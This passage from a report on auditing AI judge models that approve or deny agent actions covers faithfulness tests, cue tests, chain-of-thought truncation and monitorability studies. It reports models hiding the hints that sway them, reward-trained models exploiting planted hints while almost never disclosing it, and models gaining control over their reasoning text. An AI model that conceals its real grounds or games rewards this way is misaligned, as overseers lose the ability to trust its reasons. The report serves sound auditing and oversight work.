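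Published flip rates aren't all comparable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the runs that depart from the majority verdict, so the 18 to 2 split for the invented payment gives 10%. Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which gives 19% for the same split (36 of 190 pairs). To compare a flip rate with necessity scores, the auditor should count how many runs made without an edit differ from the recorded verdict, since necessity counts how many differ from it after an edit.

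A few repeat runs may not be enough to establish even a model's usual verdict. In Yagubyan's tests of two small, older OpenAI models, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that existing tests of faithfulness tend to overlook this variation, even though a model's explanations can also vary between runs.

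### Cited factors and measured influence

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY applied the two scores to two tasks, each with 100 synthetic cases. In the first, a model read a client profile with 18 fields, chose one of 13 financial advisors and named the three fields that had influenced it most. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and named the three most influential risks. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as jailbreak attempts (efforts to make a model ignore its safety rules) or requests for illegal advice.

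To measure necessity, the researchers replaced a client field with the most different valid value or deleted a risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they marked the other 17 client fields as unknown or deleted the other risky passages. They ran each edited case three times at temperature zero.

They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order in which a model cited its three factors with the order of the measured scores. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, -1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random orders. With three factors, swapping two adjacent ones lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

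| Model | Advisor choice, necessity | Advisor choice, sufficiency | Prompt risk, necessity | Prompt risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
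| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| **Average** | **0.349** | **0.354** | **0.431** | **0.580** |

The order in which a model cites factors therefore contains some information, but not enough to rely on for a single case. Four of the paper's eight models are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, so one model supplies half of each average. The correlations also exclude cases where all three cited factors had the same score.

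A model can order its three cited factors well and still omit a stronger one. In the advisor task, at least one uncited field scored higher than the weakest cited field on necessity in 57.6% of responses and on sufficiency in 58.1%. In the prompt task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

The lower figures don't show that the models explained their risk ratings better. If a prompt has three risky passages and the model cites all three, there is nothing left to omit, whereas an explanation of a client profile always leaves 15 of the 18 fields uncited. Three fields picked at random would match the true top three only once in 816 tries on average (if no scores tied), so the advisor explanations were far better than guesses.

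Noise may account for some of the omissions. If a judge changes its verdict 10% of the time when the case is unchanged, a field with no influence has a 27% chance of scoring above zero in three runs. Picking the highest score among 15 uncited fields makes such a chance result more likely. Pawar and colleagues don't report how often verdicts change on unchanged cases, so it's unclear how much this matters.

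Their comparison of whole sets is more favorable to the explanations. In the advisor task, the three cited fields had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. The models mostly named influential fields but left out others that were about as influential. These omissions are a problem for someone who reads the list as complete, but less of one for someone who wants a few real influences.

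In the prompt task, the models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk that was present, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice scored higher on both measures. A security team that counted citations to see what drives its risk scores would overestimate the role of jailbreaks. In the advisor task, however, the fields that the models cited most often were mostly the ones that most affected their choices.

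More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. As its reasoning setting rose from none to low, medium and high, the share of advisor responses that omitted a field with higher sufficiency fell from 76% to 60%, 48% and 40%. In the prompt task, the share fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited factors didn't improve in the same way, and in the prompt task the correlations were lower at high reasoning than with no reasoning. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted stronger client fields less often than Claude Sonnet 5 but ordered the fields it cited less accurately.

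These explanations had advantages that an ordinary justification lacks. The prompts told the models to consider whether changing each factor would alter the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it, and the researchers then measured those two properties. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of factor names. When they could use their own words, the text in each of the three positions changed between repeated queries about nine times out of ten, partly because paraphrases counted as changes. With fixed names, it changed about one time in four. Asking the models to imagine alternatives, critique their own lists or combine several attempts produced no consistent improvement.

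### How far the answers shift

Counting changed verdicts discards some information. A judge that denies a payment 95% of the time before an edit and 55% afterwards has become much less certain, although its usual verdict is the same. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure the whole shift. They sample 50 answers to the original question and 50 to each edited version, then compare the two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

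$$D=\sum_{y} P_{\text{edited}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

This is 0 if the edit leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. In the invented payment case, changing the source of the bank details lowered the share of denials from 90% to 15%. The effect is 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.90) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.10), or about 1.55. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the recipient, 0.01 for the amount and 0 for the hour. The hour's necessity of 0.10 was entirely noise, and comparing distributions removes the noise that both versions share. Small samples can still produce a difference by chance.

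A helper model, GPT-4o, first lists the concepts in each question, such as a patient's age or test results. It then writes versions of the question that remove or replace one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues estimate a concept's causal effect by averaging the divergence over its alternative values. A statistical model pools the results from related concepts across questions, which makes the estimates steadier than they would be with 50 answers alone.

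The helper also reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these mention rates and the causal effects. It is high if the explanations usually mention the concepts with large effects and rarely mention the others. (The models in this study wrote their explanations before their answers, but the calculation works in either order.)

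One medical exam question is about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, has signs of anorexia and is refusing food and fluids. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most influential concept was her mental status on arrival, "alert and oriented", with an effect of 0.32. Removing it changed the model's preferred answer from cognitive-behavioral therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. None of the model's explanations mentioned her mental status, though all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

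The model may have been right to use her mental status, since an alert patient may need inpatient care less. But a doctor who read the explanations would conclude that the decision depended on her blood pressure and pulse, not her mental status.

In another question, GPT-4o had to say which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was generally incompetent. It almost always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth but kept the ambiguity, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to its refusal to choose, perhaps because of safety training. A gate's judge could mislead in the same way, by citing an unclear request when a sensitive word had prompted the refusal.

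On 30 medical questions, the average faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models. GPT-4o's, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are weak evidence about a judge in use today. The method doesn't depend on the model, so someone building a judge could apply it to a current one.

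### Supplying the fact that was missing

Many denials cite something missing, such as "There is no approval on file." An auditor can test that reason by adding an approval and asking the model again. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asking small open models to choose among several people or films, each with a short profile. After choosing, the model named a candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

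One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out another film on the list because its profile "does not mention the director's death". When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. It didn't switch when he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, or when he added either sentence to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned.

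The irrelevant sentence controls for the possibility that any addition draws attention to a candidate. In the first run, with three models and about 380 usable questions, the model switched to the edited candidate after the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence on 25 questions. The reverse happened on 7. The odds ratio is therefore 25/7, or 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result remained statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. On the other questions, more than 90% of the total, the model switched after both sentences or after neither.

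The result did not replicate on a second set of three models, where the split was 10 to 6 (odds ratio 1.67), well within chance. The second run may have been too small to detect the effect, so it doesn't refute the first. A third run, with the original models and six candidates per question, gave an odds ratio of 2.13, which was not significant after the correction.

The strongest result, from the third run, was unrelated to the stated reasons. Adding the same irrelevant sentence moved the model's choice to the candidate it had just ruled out more often than to one it hadn't mentioned, by 36 to 9. The ruled-out candidate was often the runner-up, so a small disturbance may have been enough to change the choice. An auditor who only added a missing approval to a borderline denial and saw the verdict change could mistake the effect of such a disturbance for evidence that the stated reason was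 true.

Models often named their choice and then explained which candidate they had ruled out. Because of a programming error, the software that read the responses sometimes recorded the rejected candidate as the choice. This happened in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check. Without the correction, six comparisons would have been statistically significant instead of four.

Gates have the same weakness if software has to find the verdict in free text. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of a judge's responses contained no readable verdict, and requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. An auditor should still compare a sample of responses with the verdicts the software extracted.

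Some stated reasons can be disproved without an experiment. In Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific complaints were that a fact was missing when the profile contained it. Comparing a reason such as "There is no approval on file" with the recorded input takes less work than rerunning the judge, so it should come first.

The auditor can also ask the judge to write a change to the input that would reverse its verdict, then test whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at writing such changes. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale led to smaller edits that focused more on what people considered relevant, which made the explanations more convincing but less accurate, because the edits were less likely to change the model's decision.

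### Choosing the edit

Each of these tests can give a wrong answer if the edit doesn't suit the case. When either of two facts is enough for a denial, removing one won't change the verdict, so neither looks necessary, as with the 12,000 payment. When a denial needs two facts together, keeping only one won't reproduce it, so neither looks sufficient. The table shows the scores for a judge with no noise and no other grounds for denial.

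| What causes the denial | Necessity of each fact | Sufficiency of each fact |
|---|---|---|
| Either fact alone | 0 | 1 |
| Only the two facts together | 1 | 0 |

Measuring both necessity and sufficiency distinguishes the two patterns. In the advisor task, the two scores' rankings of the cited fields agreed only weakly, with average correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model.

The best way to catch overlapping causes is to change two facts at once. If the verdict changes only when both facts change, either one was enough to produce the original verdict. When facts interact, the auditor should keep the pair and remove everything else. This edit suits Anthropic's force-push case because the command and the remark "Clean up the PR" mattered in combination. Testing every pair soon takes many tests, since 4 facts make 6 pairs but 18 make 153. The auditor can sensibly start with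 pairs that are connected in the justification and pairs that concern the same person, account or file.

Deleting a fact from a case may not remove its influence, because the judge can infer it from the rest. In a medical example from Matton and colleagues, the models' explanations always mentioned the patient's anorexia, yet removing it hardly affected their answers. The researchers suspect that the models inferred it from the remaining details that she refused meals and believed she was overweight. If so, the small effect doesn't show that the explanations were wrong. Replacing a fact with a different value is safer than deleting it, because the judge then has a stated value to use. Where several facts point to the same conclusion, the auditor should change them together.

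An unnatural edit may cause a new verdict. For example, a judge may well deny a payment to "[UNKNOWN]" because the recipient is unknown, regardless of how it assessed the original recipient. To measure the necessity of client fields, Pawar and colleagues avoided such blanks by replacing each value with another valid one, but they used blanks to measure sufficiency. They deleted risky passages, which works because the rest of the prompt still makes sense.

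Even a valid replacement can contradict other parts of the record. If the auditor changes a new supplier to one "paid monthly for two years" but leaves the payment history empty, the judge may deny the payment because of the mismatch. Matton and colleagues checked 50 of their helper's edits on each task and found errors in 6% of the social-bias edits and 10% of the medical ones. One edit removed a patient's sex but left "he" later in the text. Another removed the vital signs but also deleted the patient's body mass index. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the edits, and every edit behind a finding about a particular case.

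The size of the change to a prompt also affects the test result. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the first-cited risk with a passage from a contrasting category, two Claude models changed their rating in 71% of runs, counting even a one-point change. Replacing it with a different example of the same risk changed the rating in only 31%. With these milder replacements, the three cited risks had almost identical scores, so the order in which they were cited no longer reflected a difference in influence. An auditor should use a large, realistic change to test whether a fact matters, and values close to the original to find where the verdict changes. The audit report should state the exact replacement, because "the amount had no effect" could mean that the verdict stayed the same when 4,800 was replaced with 4,700, or when it was replaced with 48.

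*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people and language models predict how a model would answer altered questions, but here too, the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

An edit can also affect the verdict by changing the position of other information. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, gave seven judges the same evidence about 98 proposed actions in different orders. Six of the judges changed their decisions on between 17% and 91% of the actions, and the seventh did so on 7%. If an auditor deletes the second of five facts, the last three move up, and that alone might change the verdict. The auditor can avoid this by replacing the fact with text of similar length. When testing an added sentence, the auditor can compare its effect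 with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place, as in Rastogi's study.

An auditor can measure the noise in a model's verdicts by making edits that carry no information. *Jagged Judges* (2026) repeated identical queries, added random strings to the instructions and swapped the order of opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, nine leading models changed their verdicts between 2% and 9% of the time, on cases chosen to be uncertain. An auditor can run the same kinds of tests on the disputed case, along with edits to the facts the model cited. A cited fact has measurable influence only if changing it changes the verdict more often than the uninformative edits do.

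## When the reasoning is written before the verdict

When a judge model writes its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before its verdict, an auditor can edit that reasoning as well as the facts of the case. The reasoning doesn't always shape the verdict, though builders often assume that reasons written first must be the real ones.

Suppose a judge reviews a command that deletes a folder and writes, "The folder holds only temporary files, and the user asked for a cleanup. Allow." We can't tell from this text whether the written reasoning led to the verdict. It may have, in which case the judge would have denied the command if the first sentence had mentioned customer records. Or the judge may have already decided to allow the command, and would have done so whatever it wrote.

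Even when the verdict depends on the written reasoning, a factor the reasoning doesn't mention can influence it. If the request came from an executive, the judge might look harder for grounds to allow it, find some, and base its verdict on them without mentioning that the requester's position affected the search.

### The cue test

A cue test, which changes a detail that shouldn't matter, can catch that omission. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early version, run on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models reasoned step by step through multiple-choice questions. In some prompts the correct answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36% across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned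 the cue.

Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and R1 in 39%. Disclosure was less common on harder questions, and reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it.

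Chen and colleagues trained a model in six settings where following a planted hint earned a reward even though the hinted answer was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of prompts, but it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time in five of the six settings.

An auditor of a gate needs to allow for noise when calculating a disclosure rate. Say the auditor adds the tag "preferred partner", which has no bearing on the rules, to 200 denied payments. The judge now allows 60 of them and mentions the tag in its reasoning for 15 of those, an apparent disclosure rate of 25%. But when the auditor adds a meaningless tag instead, the judge allows 12, so only about 48 of the 60 changes were due to the words "preferred partner". If all 15 mentions belong to those 48, the rate is 31%. OpenAI's researchers faced a similar problem in their tests, and Guan, Wang and colleagues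 (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter that makes such estimates more robust when noise dominates many of the cases.

Failing a cue test is strong evidence that a judge's written reasoning omits something, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete. Reasoning that mentions the partner tag may still leave out the influence of the hour, the currency or the tone of the request.

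### Cutting and editing the reasoning

The other standard test changes the written reasoning and keeps the case the same. In a truncation test, the auditor cuts the reasoning after the first sentence, makes the judge give its verdict immediately, and repeats this after the second sentence, the third and so on. If the judge gives the same verdict without any of the reasoning as it does with all of it, it didn't need the reasoning to reach that verdict. In an edit test, the auditor changes a step, for example from "the recipient is not on the approved list" to "the recipient is on the approved list", and lets the judge continue from there.

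*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced versions of both. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. Larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

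The same researchers reworded the reasoning in one test and replaced it with a row of dots in another. Rewording made little difference, so the models weren't relying on hidden signals in their exact phrasing. The dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning came from its content and not merely from the extra computation.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each test to the problem it can find.

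| What is wrong with the reasoning | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already settled on an answer and wrote reasons to fit it | Add a cue | The answer moves and the text doesn't mention the cue |
| Writing helps the model, but the words don't describe what it computes | Cut or edit the text | Performance doesn't fall as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden content | Reword the text | Performance falls although the meaning is the same |

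No single test finds all three, and as of October 2026 no leading developer had published results from a full set.

If a judge reaches the same verdict after its reasoning is truncated, this shows only that the verdict didn't depend on writing the reasoning out. A judge will deny an obviously destructive command with or without written reasoning, and "this command erases the production database" may still be the real reason. Editing the reasoning has a related weakness, because the judge can still see the original case. If the auditor writes that the recipient is approved and the record shows otherwise, a careful judge should notice the contradiction and deny the payment anyway.

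Some gates already produce data for a rough truncation test. In the two-pass review that Claude Code's auto mode had at launch, only the second pass reasoned in writing, and it reversed about 95% of the first pass's false alarms. The written reasoning probably caused many of these reversals, though the two passes may also have had different instructions. An auditor could save both answers and study the cases where they disagree, since those are the cases where the reasoning most likely affected the verdict.

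### Newer models depend less on what they write

The early results describe models that nobody would now choose as a judge. Most of the recent evidence, which is more relevant to a current gate, suggests that written reasoning has become less dependable since then.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's choices in building a model affect monitorability, which here means how well an observer can identify what a model is doing from its reasoning. As proxies, they measured how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can shape its reasoning text on request, which is called controllability.

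Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better before any further training, could do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

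Upgrading a gate's judge may make its verdicts more accurate but less dependent on the written reasoning, because new models improve by getting better at prediction. This means test results from the old judge don't carry over to the new one.

Neither measure shows that the reasoning is false. A model may still write down its real grounds even if it can decide without doing so or disguise its reasoning. The developers' own reports are also mixed, according to Davies and Bearman. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models and has more control over what it writes. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models but no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for length. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits,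 though less in its more powerful models.

Tests at the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for oversight (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

However, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors which read a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who compared reasoning lengths only among answers that a hint had already changed.

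Developers may also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Monitorability improved in all three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. But a judge's reasoning can be informative without being faithful. "The recipient is new, so this looks like fraud" predicts a denial very well, even if the judge had already decided to deny because of the currency and then picked the most plausible-sounding reason.

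### Labels that shouldn't matter

Most of this research concerns models that answer questions or carry out tasks. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) instead ran cue tests on judge models and compared three ways of asking for a verdict. Five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) judged pairs of summaries, picking the better one or declaring a tie.

In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither had much claim to be better. Two people who checked 100 pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties. The researchers then changed only the labels on the summaries:

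- **Hidden.** The judge saw no labels.
- **True.** One label attributed the first summary to a language model and the other attributed the second to an older, extractive method, which picks sentences out of the document.
- **Inverted.** The two labels changed places.
- **Placebo.** The summaries carried official-looking badges that meant nothing.

(With paraphrases from one model, even the "true" labels were right about only one of the two summaries.)

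Each judge worked under three protocols. In the first, it gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it was prompted to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations. The notes were then locked, the judge scored the summaries from the notes alone, and the total scores determined the ranking.

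The table averages the five judges' verdicts, with about 1,000 comparisons per judge in each condition. Each cell lists the share of verdicts that favored the first summary, the share that were ties, and the share that favored the second.

| Labels | Explain afterwards | Judge by criteria | Lock the evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 51% / 0% / 49% | 14% / 76% / 9% | 5% / 89% / 5% |
| True | 92% / 0% / 8% | 79% / 14% / 7% | 6% / 89% / 5% |
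| Inverted | 86% / 0% / 14% | 78% / 14% / 8% | 6% / 89% / 6% |
| Placebo | 76% / 0% / 24% | 58% / 16% / 26% | 6% / 89% / 6% |

When the judges explained their choice after making it, a label turned an even split into a near-unanimous preference for the summary credited to a language model. Three of the five judges chose that summary every time. Meaningless badges also had a large effect, though not always in the same direction. Four judges moved toward the first summary, while Qwen2.5-7B chose the second 77% of the time.

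Judging by criteria helped only while the labels were hidden. Judges then recognized most ties, but when they saw the true labels, the share of ties fell from 76% to 14%, and almost all of the lost ties became verdicts for the first summary. Tapwal and colleagues call this protocol more susceptible than the first protocol because its verdicts changed more. But judges that explained afterwards started at about 50%, so their verdicts had less room to change, and they still ended up following the label more often.

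The criteria protocol isn't a clean test of reasoning before the verdict, either. Tapwal and colleagues say the judge works through the criteria before it decides, but their printed prompt asks for the verdict first and then the explanation. If the judge followed that order, it wrote its explanation after the verdict in both of the first two protocols.

Locking the evidence almost eliminated the labels' effect. No judge's preference for the first summary rose by more than one percentage point when the true labels appeared. In a separate test, the judges gave a verdict under inverted labels and then saw the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they had given the verdict before explaining it, 76% to 82% when they had judged by criteria, and 5% to 22% when they had locked their evidence.

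Some of that stability comes from the ties. A judge that declares a tie nine times out of ten has few preferences for a label to influence. Ties were usually correct here, and the few remaining preferences split almost evenly, so the result is still good. But it doesn't show how locking would perform on cases with a clear right answer, which are common for a gate. Builders who adapted locking would also have to decide how the gate should treat a tie, because sending nine cases in ten to a person would defeat the gate's purpose.

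The judges could see the labels while writing their notes, so the labels could have influenced which evidence they recorded. Hiding the labels would prevent this, whereas locking the notes only stops a judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict.

The results with inverted labels are harder to interpret, so the hidden, true and placebo conditions are better evidence. In the main text, Tapwal and colleagues report that judges who explained their verdicts afterwards hardly moved toward the side that the wrong labels favored. In the appendix, they describe the same protocol as strongly anchored to the labels. The counts show a preference for the first summary, which neither account easily explains if the two summaries were equivalent and the labels were really swapped.

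### What happened to the rationales

Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for opposites, the average change for each of the five judges was between 0.75 and 0.81. They take this as evidence of substantial rewriting. But under their formula, two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5. It is hard to see how two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries could reach 0.75, so the absolute figures are best set aside.

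They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label or a description of the other label. Mistral-7B scored 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other three at most 0.10. A judge whose explanations leaned each way equally often would score 0.5, so the judges differed, but these scores don't show that explanations generally adopted the favored label's language.

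In two other experiments with clearer results, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its content. These changes moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward the altered summary when judges gave their reasons afterwards, 8% to 14% when they judged by criteria, and 0% to 2% when they locked the evidence.

The rationales followed the same order. When judges explained their verdicts afterwards, 30% to 55% of explanations for the padded summary used language that matched the trick, such as praising the longer text for its detail. The shares were 48% to 70% when they judged by criteria and 15% to 26% when they locked the evidence. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference that has another cause. For example, "completeness" is a good reason to prefer a summary, but a judge can easily cite it for one that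 is merely long.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, and didn't measure the overhead of evidence locking. They also treat stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still misreport why it preferred a summary.

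### Changing the errors a judge lists

Locked notes are useful only if the score depends on them. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested this dependence directly in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* They used three open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters as judges to rate summaries and stories from 1 to 5. Before giving a rating, each judge listed the errors it found, with the passage, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5 for each. The researchers then altered the list and had the judge produce the rating again.

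The ranges below cover nine combinations of judge and dataset.

| Change to the list of errors | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Severity numbers raised by 1 | 13% to 34% |
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 21% to 68% |
| Comments rewritten to sound 2 levels worse | 8% to 60% |
| Numbers and comments both made 2 levels worse | 26% to 79% |
| Two errors removed | 7% to 80% |
| A critical error added that covers the whole text | 19% to 71% |

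Most ratings of stories stayed the same even though the added error came with the highest severity and a comment that it completely compromised the text's quality. When one judge checked summaries for factual accuracy, removing all but one of the errors it had listed changed only about a third of its ratings.

Removing errors wrongly lowered the rating in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for certain judges and criteria. The judges' ratings also tended to depend more on how severe a comment sounded than on the severity number beside it.

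A five-point scale hides small shifts, and a text already rated 1 can't fall lower. The judges could also still read the text, so a judge that found no sign of the invented critical error might reasonably have ignored it. An unchanged rating therefore isn't always a fault, but it does show that the error list wasn't the only basis for the rating. Someone who read "two minor errors, 4 out of 5" and concluded that fixing them would earn a 5 would often be wrong. In one set of results, 74% of the texts rated 4 stayed below 5 even after the researchers lowered the severity of every error by two.

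Terentowicz and colleagues point to one design that avoids the problem. In a system called TIGERScore, a model lists errors with penalties, and the score is the sum of those penalties. The list is a fully faithful account of the score, because nothing else goes into it. However, TIGERScore's scores agree less well with people's ratings, presumably because when a model sets the final score itself, the score can reflect things that aren't on the list.

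### When the text can serve as a record

If a program computes the verdict only from the judge's written findings, an auditor can treat those findings as a record of the decision. MetaPermit works this way, using fixed questions and written rules. However, the record covers only the last step, from findings to verdict. If the model answers "no" to "Do the payment details match the request?", that answer is an accurate reason for the gate's verdict, but finding out why the model answered "no" requires a separate test.

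When the same judge writes the reasoning and then gives the verdict, the reasoning is a hypothesis about what caused the verdict. The hypothesis is stronger if the judge usually reaches a different verdict on that case without the reasoning, if the verdict changes to match when an auditor edits the step that supposedly decided it, and if the judge discloses most of the cues that sway it on similar cases. These results apply only to the model version and prompt the auditor tested. The auditor still needs to test whether the facts cited in the reasoning are necessary and sufficient for the verdict, because an unmentioned detail can skew the reasoning even if the judge then follows it faithfully.

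Many models now reason privately before they write anything that the gate records, so a rationale that precedes the verdict in the log may still have been written after the decision. The same is true of a summary of the private reasoning, and an auditor who has only the summary can run cue tests but can't cut or edit the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw text. A company that buys its judge from a developer should find out whether it will also get the raw text before it relies on the rationale.

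An auditor learns more from a factor the reasoning mentions than from one it omits. If a judge writes "the requester is an executive, so the usual limit need not apply", the auditor can change the requester and see whether the verdict changes. If the reasoning never mentions the requester, that is very weak evidence that the requester's position didn't matter.

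## Whether faithfulness scores and judge models can be trusted

A judge model denies a payment with this justification: "Considering the recipient, the amount, the currency, the hour, the source account and the payment history, this payment should not go through." An auditor finds that changing the currency reverses the verdict, then checks whether the justification mentions the currency. It does, so the justification passes. It would also have passed if the hour or the source account had decided the case, because it lists every fact the judge received.

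### Counting harmless mentions too

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model could get a perfect score on a widely used faithfulness test by repeating its whole input as its explanation. The test inserts words into questions and measures how often the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the model's answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was 99.8% confident that a text left open whether an older man was outdoors. When the researchers described a building in the text as "greyish", the model became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the word. The test counts this omission against the model.

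The remedy is to count mentions of harmless insertions as well. Let *H* be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, *F* the share of harmless ones they mention, and *k* the number of influential insertions divided by the number of harmless ones. The correlation between being influential and being mentioned is

$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(H-F)}{\sqrt{(Hk+F)\,\big((1-H)k+(1-F)\big)}}$$

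This correlation is 0 when explanations mention harmless details as often as influential ones. It is undefined when they mention every detail, because there is then no variation in what is mentioned.

Correlation is a different problem. Suppose an auditor inserts 1,000 details into various cases and asks the same judge for short justifications, then thorough ones.

| | Short | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
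| Influential details mentioned | 50% | 90% |
| Harmless details mentioned | 5% | 30% |
| Correlation if 20 of the 1,000 details are influential | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Correlation if 500 of the 1,000 details are influential | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The short justifications score higher in one row and the thorough ones in the other, although the judge behaves the same way in both. When few details influence the decision, as is usual with random insertions, the score depends mostly on how often the justifications mention details that had no effect. On one of the study's datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer, so measuring faithfulness by correlation made Qwen's concise explanations look more faithful.

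Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations at several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, plot *H* against *F* for each length, and compute the area under the outer edge of the points. A score of 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect. The invented judge scores 0.85 regardless of how many details are influential.

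Across 75 models from 13 families, Siegel and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure they considered. But they used everyday reasoning tasks, where an accurate model gains little by concealing how it decides. They also counted any appearance of the inserted word in an explanation as a mention, so a judge that wrote "the payment is in euros" as background would get credit for citing the currency as a reason.

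### Consistency between the verdict and the text

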